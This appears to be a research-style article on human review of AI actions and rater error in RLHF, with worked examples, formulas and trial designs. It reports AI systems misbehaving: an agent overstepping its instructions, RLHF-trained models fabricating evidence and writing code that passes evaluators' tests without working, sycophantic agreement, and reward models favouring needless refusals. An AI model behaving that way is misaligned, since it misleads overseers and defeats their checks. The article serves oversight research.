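An operator can also ask people to review fewer items. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 actions a day, 12 of them bad, and a reviewer has 100 minutes to check them. The reviewer can spend 30 seconds on every action, or five minutes on each of 20 that an automatic filter picks. These 20 include 10 of the 12 bad actions.

| | All 200 actions | 20 selected actions |
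|---|---|---|
| Bad actions among those reviewed | 12 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 50% | 80% |
| Bad actions caught | 6 | 8 |
| Bad actions that get through | 6 | 4 |

The detection rates are assumptions, but there are two reasons to expect a higher rate on the short list. The reviewer has ten times as long for each item, and half of the items are bad, so errors are no longer rare. The benefit depends on how many of the bad actions the filter selects. If it selected only seven, the reviewer would catch 5.6 on average, fewer than by skimming everything.

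Two bad actions in the example never reach the reviewer. To find out what the filter misses, the operator can mix in randomly chosen actions from the other 180. This is slow, because ten random extras a day would include a bad action only about once every nine days. The reviewer shouldn't know which items are random, or they may skim them.

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, works partly like such a filter. It lets most actions through, blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous, and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. But Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had overstepped its instructions. The company advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

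Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all the changes together. Reviewers are interrupted less often and can see how the changes fit together, which would make it easier to notice, for example, that a program never subtracts refunds. This suits work that the operator can undo. A payment or a deletion needs a decision before it happens, and if such requests are few, reviewers are more likely to read each one properly.

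## Estimating what rater error does to the trained model

A rater's mistakes in comparing answers can have wider effects than a reviewer's approval of a bad action, because the comparisons help to fit a reward model that may score millions of other answers. The harm depends more on whether the mistakes all favour the same kind of answer than on how many labels are wrong.

### Random mistakes and shared habits

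Suppose that careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that raters record the opposite of what they meant in a random fraction e of cases. A wins whenever a rater prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and slips:

observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Suppose raters would prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time if they made no mistakes, but random errors reverse 10% of their choices. A then wins 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, its lead shrinks from 1.10 points to 0.85, though A stays ahead at any error rate below 50%. Strong preferences shrink the most. A 99% preference gives a lead of 4.60 points, which the same error rate cuts to 2.11, so random errors can make a dangerous answer look only moderately bad.

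Now suppose that raters choose the longer answer without reading in a fraction q of cases. If careful raters would choose the longer answer with probability p, then

observed preference for the longer answer = q + (1 − q)p.

With p at 40% and q at 20%, the longer answer wins 52% of the time, and the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. If the raters had clicked at random in those 20% of cases, the longer answer would have won only 42% of the time and the order would have been right. (Random clicking on 20% of items is the same as slipping on 10%, because half the random clicks happen to be what the rater would have chosen.)

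The table shows how often a majority of independent raters would pick the longer, worse answer.

| Raters per comparison | 20% of choices random | 20% of choices go to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 52% |
| 101 | 5% | 66% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% | 90% |

Adding raters nearly eliminates the error from random mistakes, but it makes the error from a shared habit of choosing the longer answer more certain. Close comparisons are the easiest to reverse. If careful raters choose the longer answer 45% of the time, the habit only has to affect 9% of choices before most raters choose it, compared with 29% if careful raters choose it 30% of the time.

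A developer who knows the rate of random slips can undo their effect:

p = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that includes this kind of correction, and suggests that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. At 50% the formula divides by zero, because the labels are then random. The correction also makes the estimate worse when raters share a habit. With an e of 10%, it changes the 52% above to 52.5%, which is further from the true 40%. Some tests of such corrections can't reveal this problem. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested its method by flipping 20% or 40% of the labels in existing datasets.

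An operator can find out which kind of error its raters make by using two sets of gold questions, one in which the longer answer is better and one in which it is worse. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time when they read the answers, but in 20% of cases they pick the longer one without reading. They will make mistakes on 8% of the first set and 28% of the second. Reporting only the average error rate, 18%, would hide this difference. The same method can reveal a preference for lists, a confident tone or the left-hand side of the screen.

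### Which effects of feedback are hardest to repair

| Effect of feedback on raters | Likely kind of error | Would more raters help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost effort | Random if raters click anywhere, systematic if they share a shortcut | Only with random clicking |
| Haste | Mostly random on short items, but long answers encourage shortcuts | Partly |
| Conformity | Systematic, towards the answer raters expect others to choose | No |
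| Shifted bias | Systematic, towards approving or rejecting too much | No |

The evidence for this sorting comes mostly from outside AI training. In the headline experiment, the deadline made people worse at telling true from false but didn't make them favour either answer, which is the pattern random error would produce. The tennis umpires, by contrast, began to call more close balls in. Lost effort is the hardest to classify, because the tumour-labelling experiment measured how careless workers became but not whether they made the same mistakes.

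A shift in rater bias harms approvals more than comparisons. A rater who becomes stricter about both answers in a pair by the same amount will still choose the same one, but a rater who labels single answers "good" or "bad" will reject more of them. If a message makes raters stricter only about risky-sounding answers, however, it will also change their comparisons, and the reward model may learn to score needless refusals too highly.

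### How training enlarges a small bias

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculated what might happen if distressing work changes raters' preferences. Suppose 20% of judgements come from distressed raters, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. The comforting answer's overall share rises by 3 percentage points (20% × 15), however many raters the operator hires.

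Shared working conditions also make the bias harder to measure. If N raters work in groups of n, and the judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of only 0.1 makes 1,000 raters in groups of 200 equivalent to about 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis without data and nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

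A rise from 50% to 53% gives the comforting answer a lead of only 0.12 points in the reward model. But training then favours whatever scores well, while a penalty of strength λ keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

exp(lead / λ).

With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. If the model originally gave comforting answers 30% of the time and they all had this lead, training would raise that to 59%, or to 83% with λ at 0.05. Real training does not reach this ideal, so these figures only illustrate how a bias too small to notice in the labels could become obvious in the model.

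*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same process for models that agree with a user's false belief. If agreeing answers score higher on average than those that correct the user, even a little training makes the model agree more often. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have the same effect. The effect is small if the original model almost always corrects the user, because training then has few agreeing answers to favour. In the paper's computational experiments, such gaps in score were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up tested.

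Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. This works only if the developer already suspects the bias and can detect it in each answer.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if the system recorded the wrong choice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

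People pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

The 91% failure rate doesn't mean that 91% of raters' preferences are meaningless. In about a third of cases, people described the response they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered it without checking the one on the screen. The page also showed only one response, whereas many rating platforms keep both visible. Language models first sorted the explanations, though Wu reports that all their classifications were checked by hand.

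The experiment shows that asking raters to explain a recorded choice is a poor way to check that it was recorded correctly. If a software fault had reversed some labels, most of these raters would probably have justified the wrong ones. An operator who sends raters a summary of their choices should therefore show them both answers and ask them to choose again, instead of asking them to defend the recorded choice.

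### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In a separate experiment, Wu measured how reversed labels affect a reward model. He took Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data. The reward signal was the average amount by which a model scored the preferred response above the other one on 8,552 unaltered test pairs. For the model with 86 million parameters, the signal halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed, and for the model with 2 billion, it halved at 32.6%.

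Developers more often look at pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. For the smaller model, this accuracy hardly changed at first.

| Labels reversed | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs where the model changed its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The formula for random slips explains much of this. Reversing labels at random shrinks every lead but leaves the same answer ahead, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the lead. The model's new errors and new correct judgements also largely cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, the figures imply that the model went from right to wrong on about 6% of test pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%.

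A developer could make up for a halved signal by halving the penalty λ if every lead shrank equally. The changed choices and the model's growing reliance on length are better signs of damage. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random errors had weakened what the model learned about quality, and a preference for length made up more of what remained. Random mistakes by raters can therefore cause systematic mistakes by the reward model.

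Wu also reversed every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads. This nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. The result is worrying because raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs, but it shows the damage from consistently misjudging those pairs. Indecision would do less damage, because an unsure rater who guesses gets about half of them right.

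Finally, Wu used the reward models to select from 64 responses that another model had written for each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, either among the first few or among all 64, and a reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Selecting with a model trained on the original labels raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were reversed, and at 50% selection was effectively no better than picking at random. The 0.335 gain may be exaggerated, because the model that scored the responses was trained on the same labels as the model that selected them.

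Every reward model, even the one trained on coin flips, gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This had to happen because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A rising reward score during selection is therefore no evidence that the answers are improving. Developers need a separate judgement of the selected answers, from careful people or an objective test.

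Other work has also found that reward models can tolerate a moderate amount of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model remained competitive when 25% of its training labels were random, and learned essentially nothing when all of them were. The noise harmed its judgements about safety less than its judgements on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

Nobody knows how much error real datasets contain. Wu estimates 10% to 15% for Anthropic's comparisons, so he made his reversals in data that already contained errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the typical rater in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores, meaning scores at least 15 points apart, to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. Some of those gaps may be justified, because answers to similar prompts can differ in quality.

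### Wrong answers that convince careful raters

Effort can reduce random and careless mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes that people made even when they tried hard. They had people judge a model's work from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

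The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One imitated human judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other was based on users' general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approvals | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
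| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work more often, but it was hardly more often correct. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests, so reminding the evaluators to work harder would probably not have helped much.

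The cause of these results is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the story.

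When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and changed the instructions, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again in the new set-up, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the model no longer got worse as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the programming experiment or the experiment with the other reward model.

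In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier posting of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the missing text as a way to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The experiment is therefore a reasonable warning about such raters, but a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The human error rates still show that people can judge a model less accurately after it has been trained, even when they try to judge it well.

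The most promising remedy in these experiments is to base the reward on better information. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Another remedy, a detector that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did little better than chance on the models in these experiments, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. An operator who has to rely on raters can at least give them the source document and enough time to use it.

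### Can automation make rater error unimportant?

A developer might reply that rater error no longer matters much, because software can filter out bad labels, AI models can write the judgements, and automatic tests can check the answers.

Filtering works well on random mistakes but can strengthen a bias that raters share. Suppose three raters judge each pair from the earlier example, and each rater has a 52% chance of choosing the longer, worse answer. If the operator discards every pair on which they disagree, the longer answer wins 56% of the remaining pairs.

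AI judges have their own biases, even though they don't get tired or bored. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. They then compared AI models' choices with the majority choice of three people, using 100 pairs for each kind of change. Three commercial AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer judges may do better, but an operator would need human judgements to find out.

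The reward models in the study, trained on a widely used preference dataset, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. In a sample of that dataset, when only one answer used jargon, raters had chosen the more technical answer 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. This suggests that a slight bias in the labels can become a strong bias in the model, though the researchers did not confirm this by retraining the models without the bias in the labels. Adding training pairs that labelled the padded or flattering answer as worse reduced the overall disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

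Wu also tested fifteen AI judges by falsely telling them they had chosen the other response. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When he told the judges that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median judge switched 91% of the time. Ordinary judging systems don't apply this pressure, but one that passes along a user's opinion might.

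Automatic tests are the strongest part of the reply. If a program either works or fails, a developer doesn't need a rater to guess which. But people have to decide what to test, and the model in Wen's experiment learned to write programs that passed two simple tests without working properly. Automatic scoring can also fail unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring fault in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, that people found by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

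Some methods use AI labels for most of the data and a smaller number of human labels to correct them. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 similar pairs, and people also judge 1,000 of them. If the people read carefully and pick the longer answer 40% of the time, the operator can lower the AI's figure by 30 percentage points. If they instead pick the longer answer without reading in 20% of cases and read carefully in the rest, they will choose it 52% of the time. The operator will then subtract only 18 points, so the habit of a few raters leaves the figure for all 100,000 pairs 12 points too high.

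*ABC-Align* (2026) proposes a way to control an AI labeller's bias. It includes a simulation in which the AI labeller is systematically biased and the human labels contain only random noise. This is a fair test if human raters' mistakes are random. An operator who uses human labels to correct an AI labeller has to check that assumption first, and should spend some of the money saved by automation on giving the raters more time and better instructions.

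## Testing a feedback scheme before adopting it

Most experiments on feedback used different raters and simpler tasks, so an operator should test a new scheme on some of its own raters before giving it to everyone. In a randomised trial, the operator randomly chooses which raters get the new feedback and which carry on as before, then compares the groups, or "arms".

### Running the trial

A data team could proceed as follows.

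1. Choose one main outcome, such as accuracy on hidden gold questions, and the smallest improvement that would justify the scheme's cost.
2. Give all raters the ordinary task for a week or two, with hidden gold mixed in, and record each rater's score.
3. Randomly assign raters, not items, to the arms, and run all the arms at the same time.
4. Keep measuring everyone with hidden gold that the feedback never reveals or discusses.
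5. Record who leaves, when, and from which arm.
6. Stop on a date fixed beforehand, and compare the arms week by week as well as overall.

Assigning items rather than raters to receive feedback would require fewer raters, because each rater would get feedback on some items and not on others. But raters who learn something from one item will apply it to the next, so their judgements on the items without feedback would improve too, and the trial would understate the benefit. If raters discuss their work with each other, the operator may need to assign whole teams to get feedback or not.

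*On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) warns against posting each arm as a separate job on a crowdsourcing site, since workers may choose the one they prefer. Running the arms one after another is also risky, because different people are online at different times. Pay should be the same in every arm. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) found in an experiment with 359 Mechanical Turk workers that pay had no substantial influence on performance but did affect who stayed.

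The first weeks of ordinary work also give uncommitted raters time to leave before the operator assigns anyone to an arm. *Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes* reports that online studies can lose over 75% of participants within a week, mostly between screening and the first session. Losing raters before assignment limits which raters the results apply to, but it doesn't make the arms unequal.

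The weekly comparison shows whether the benefit comes from novelty. If the new feedback raises accuracy by 5 points in the first week, 3 in the second and 1 in each of the next two, the average gain is 2.5 points, but the operator should expect about 1 point from then on. If the gain is still shrinking at the end of the trial, the operator should extend it.

### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (the trial's "power"). If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

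n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.3011 / 0.0009, or about 2,620 judgements per arm.

Judgements by the same rater are not independent, because a careful rater tends to be right repeatedly and a careless one wrong repeatedly. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of judgements needed:

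design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of gold judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. A ρ of 0.1 means that raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around the 80% average. With 50 judgements per rater, the design effect is 5.9. Each arm then needs about 15,500 judgements, which means about 310 raters.

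| Gold judgements per rater | Design effect | Raters needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 500 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 310 |
| 200 | 20.9 | 270 |

Asking each rater more gold questions soon stops reducing the uncertainty in the result. Even with an unlimited number, the trial would need about 260 raters per arm, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which raters happen to be in which arm.

The operator can reduce that uncertainty by adjusting for raters' scores from before the trial. This multiplies the number of raters needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between raters' earlier and later scores. With an r of 0.7, about 160 raters per arm would be enough.

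Given these numbers, small experiments that found no effect may have missed a real one. Suppose a trial has 45 raters per arm, each answering 50 gold questions, with no adjustment for earlier scores. It would detect a real rise from 80% to 83% less than one time in five. If the two arms scored exactly the same, the 95% confidence interval would still run from a loss of about 5.5 points to a gain of 5.5. Jin and colleagues' first leaderboard experiment found no significant difference, but it had about 45 workers per group, so the result is only weak evidence that leaderboards don't work.

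Positive results from small trials are also unreliable. With 45 raters per arm, a measured gain must be at least 5.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, any significant result would therefore overstate it by at least 80%. An operator with few raters should report the whole confidence interval, rather than only that the scheme "worked" or "didn't work".

### The missing experiment on lateness

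No experiment described so far isolates the effect of telling raters that they were late. A trial with five arms could do it.

All raters would compare pairs of AI answers and aim to finish each pair in two minutes. In the arms with a deadline, the text would disappear after two minutes but the buttons would remain, so raters who ran out of time could still choose. In the other arms, the text would stay on the screen. Two of the first four arms would also show a message after each late answer: "That answer took more than two minutes." Raters in those two arms would know from the start that late answers still count.

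Raters in the fifth arm would have the deadline and the message, but the operator would also tell them at the start, and remind them after each late answer, that late answers won't go into the training data. The operator can make this true by using those answers only to measure the trial's results.

| Comparison | What a difference in accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Deadline alone against neither deadline nor message | The effect of having less time to read |
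| Message alone against neither deadline nor message | Whether the message changes accuracy when raters can take as long as they like |
| Deadline and message against deadline alone | Whether the message changes accuracy when reading time is already limited |
| Deadline, message and discarding against deadline and message | The effect of saying that late work will be discarded |

The operator should include late answers when it calculates accuracy, and should also record time spent and dropout. It should put the mistake in the first paragraph of some gold items and in the last paragraph of others. If the message makes raters hurry, they will probably miss more of the mistakes in the last paragraph while still catching those in the first.

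At 310 raters per arm, the trial would need 1,550 people, or about 800 if earlier scores help as much as in the example above. To detect a 3-point difference between the message's effect with a deadline and its effect without one, the operator would need twice as many raters in each of the first four arms. The operator should therefore choose the most important comparison before the trial and treat the others as exploratory.

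The target time also has to be short enough that most raters occasionally miss it. If only 30% of raters see the message, and it raises their accuracy by 3 points, the arm's average rises by 0.9 points. Detecting that would take about eleven times as many raters as if everyone saw it. Edixhoven, Qiu and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem in *Improving Reactions to Rejection in Crowdsourcing Through Self-Reflection*, a study of how workers react to having work rejected. They recruited 460 people to get at least 50 rejected workers in each of three groups. Comparing only the late raters would not solve the problem here, because the deadline and the message can both change who is late.

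The operator should pay for late answers in every arm and say so at the start. Without a clear promise of pay, more people might leave the arm in which raters are told about discarding. In *Crowdsourcing from the worker's perspective*, Cole, Sullivan and colleagues surveyed 252 Mechanical Turk workers, and over half said they were more likely to abandon a task when they doubted that the requester would accept and pay for their work.

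### Improvements that aren't real

| Apparent improvement | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree more | They have learned to guess what others will say | Accuracy on gold items that most raters get wrong |
| Average accuracy rises | Weak raters have left | Earlier scores of those who left and stayed in each arm |
| Raters catch more bad outputs | They reject more of everything | Rate of wrongly rejected good outputs, and d′ |

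Even average accuracy on hidden gold items may not reveal conformity. Suppose that the popular answer is right on 90 of 100 gold items and wrong on the other ten. Before the new scheme, raters are right 85% of the time on the 90 items and 35% of the time on the other ten, for an average of 80%. Under the new scheme, they start guessing what others will say, and these figures become 90% and 15%. Agreement between pairs of raters rises from about 73% to 81%, and average accuracy rises to 82.5%. But raters have become much worse on the ten items where a careful minority was most useful, so the operator should report accuracy on those items separately.

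Dropout can create a false improvement too. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that people in online experiments often quit at different rates in different groups, so the groups are no longer comparable. In one example, described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of the people who had to justify their views on gun control quit, mostly opponents, while nobody quit the control group. As a result, justifying their views appeared to make people more supportive of gun control.

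A feedback trial might have 300 raters in each arm, of whom 240 are 85% accurate and 60 are 60% accurate, for an average of 80%. If the feedback teaches nobody anything but drives away 40 of the weaker raters, the average among those who stay is 83%. The operator could mistake this increase for the improvement the feedback was meant to produce.

Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, recommend plotting dropout in each arm at every stage to show when people leave and whether the new feedback might be why. They also describe ways to calculate how far dropout could have distorted a result. The most cautious is to calculate the result twice, giving the missing people the worst possible scores and then the best. In the example, the 40 missing raters could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the true effect could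 be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 5.3.

The operator can narrow the range if the feedback sometimes drives raters away but never persuades anyone to stay. To match the loss, the operator removes the 40 least accurate raters from the control arm, which gives a control average of 83.1%. Removing the 40 most accurate instead gives 79.2%. The effect on raters who would have stayed with or without feedback is therefore between zero and 3.8 points, so the operator can't conclude that the feedback made anyone more accurate.

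An operator may still want a feedback scheme that makes weak raters leave, since the raters who stay will produce better labels. But the scheme would then be a way of selecting raters, which the operator could do more directly by testing them before hiring.

Reviewers who get feedback may catch more bad outputs only because they have become stricter. To check for this, the operator needs plenty of good outputs among the hidden gold, so that it can measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. It can also add a group that gets no feedback, only the instruction "Reject if in doubt". If that group catches as many bad outputs as the group with feedback and wrongly rejects no more good ones, the feedback is not worth its extra cost.

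### When a message is untrue

Some experiments work only if raters believe something false, as Chandler and Kapelner's tumour-labelling experiment did. An operator should first look for an honest version of the experiment. In the lateness trial, for example, the operator really does leave the late answers out of the training data.

According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, ethics codes allow deception only when honest alternatives aren't feasible. Researchers must then tell participants the truth afterwards, which is called debriefing, and let them withdraw their data. Online participants who close the browser halfway through can miss both. An operator can avoid this by messaging everyone who started, including those who quit: "We told you that your answers would be deleted. We kept them, because we were studying how that message affects people's work. You can ask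 us to delete them now, and you will keep your pay." (This wording is invented.)

Withdrawals are another kind of dropout. If people who saw an unpleasant message are more likely to withdraw their data, the arms will again become unequal, so the operator should count withdrawals by arm.

The operator should get raters' consent before the trial starts. It can tell them that it is testing different messages and will explain the details afterwards, without revealing which message each person will see. Everyone should read the same consent form, since knowing about the trial may change how people work. Raters who depend on the operator for their income may not feel free to refuse, so they should not lose pay or future work if they do. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises following the practices of ethics boards even when a company has no board or its trial does not legally count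 as research, and telling people how their data will be used.

True messages can also hurt people. Edixhoven and colleagues found that rejected workers felt better if they had answered questions about their own work before learning of the rejection. An operator could add such questions to all arms of a trial in which people receive bad news.

### What to disclose

People who reuse a dataset need to know what its raters were told and shown. For example, if raters earned a bonus for matching the majority, high agreement between them is much weaker evidence that their judgements are good.

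| Subject | What the operator should report |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text, with the date of every change |
| Messages | The exact wording, what triggered each message and how many raters received it |
| Displays | Screenshots, including any timers, scores, rankings or other raters' answers |
| Pay | Rates, bonuses and penalties, and whether late or rejected work was paid |
| Gold questions | How many stayed hidden, how many the raters saw and who wrote the answers |
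| Exclusions and dropout | How many raters started, left or lost access, and which answers the operator removed |
| Untrue messages | The reason for them, and how the operator debriefed raters |

A report on human oversight of a deployed AI system should also give the number of planted errors, the share reviewers caught and the share of good actions they rejected.

Current standards cover only part of this. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, asks in its checklist whether a paper includes the full instructions to participants, screenshots where applicable and details of pay. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) answers "not applicable" because it analyses two preference datasets that other researchers collected. Readers of such a paper have to rely on the documentation of the original datasets.

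*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including the instructions, pay and protections they give people who produce training data. None specifically covers feedback to raters on their judgements. Ramírez and colleagues' checklist for crowdsourcing experiments comes closer to covering it, since it includes training, gold questions, dropout and communication with workers.

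Researchers often leave basic details out of their papers. Of the 171 crowdsourcing experiments that Ramírez and colleagues examined, 61.4% explicitly reported the instructions and only 9.9% described dropout. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine 2,667 rating tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but released adequate guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned training for 18.7%. Reporting did not clearly jump after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. The audit had no category for feedback to raters, so it can't show how often papers describe that feedback.

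Some datasets disclose useful details that others could copy. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging quality, includes the raters' instructions, pictures of the interface and a summary of the consent materials. It also reports that some raters typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, while others took part through their law firms' unpaid work. The documentation of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human preferences between AI answers, describes how raters at one of its suppliers can appeal against bad reviews and ratings. An operator that publishes such details could add the wording of the messages raters received, which would take little extra work if it had saved each version.
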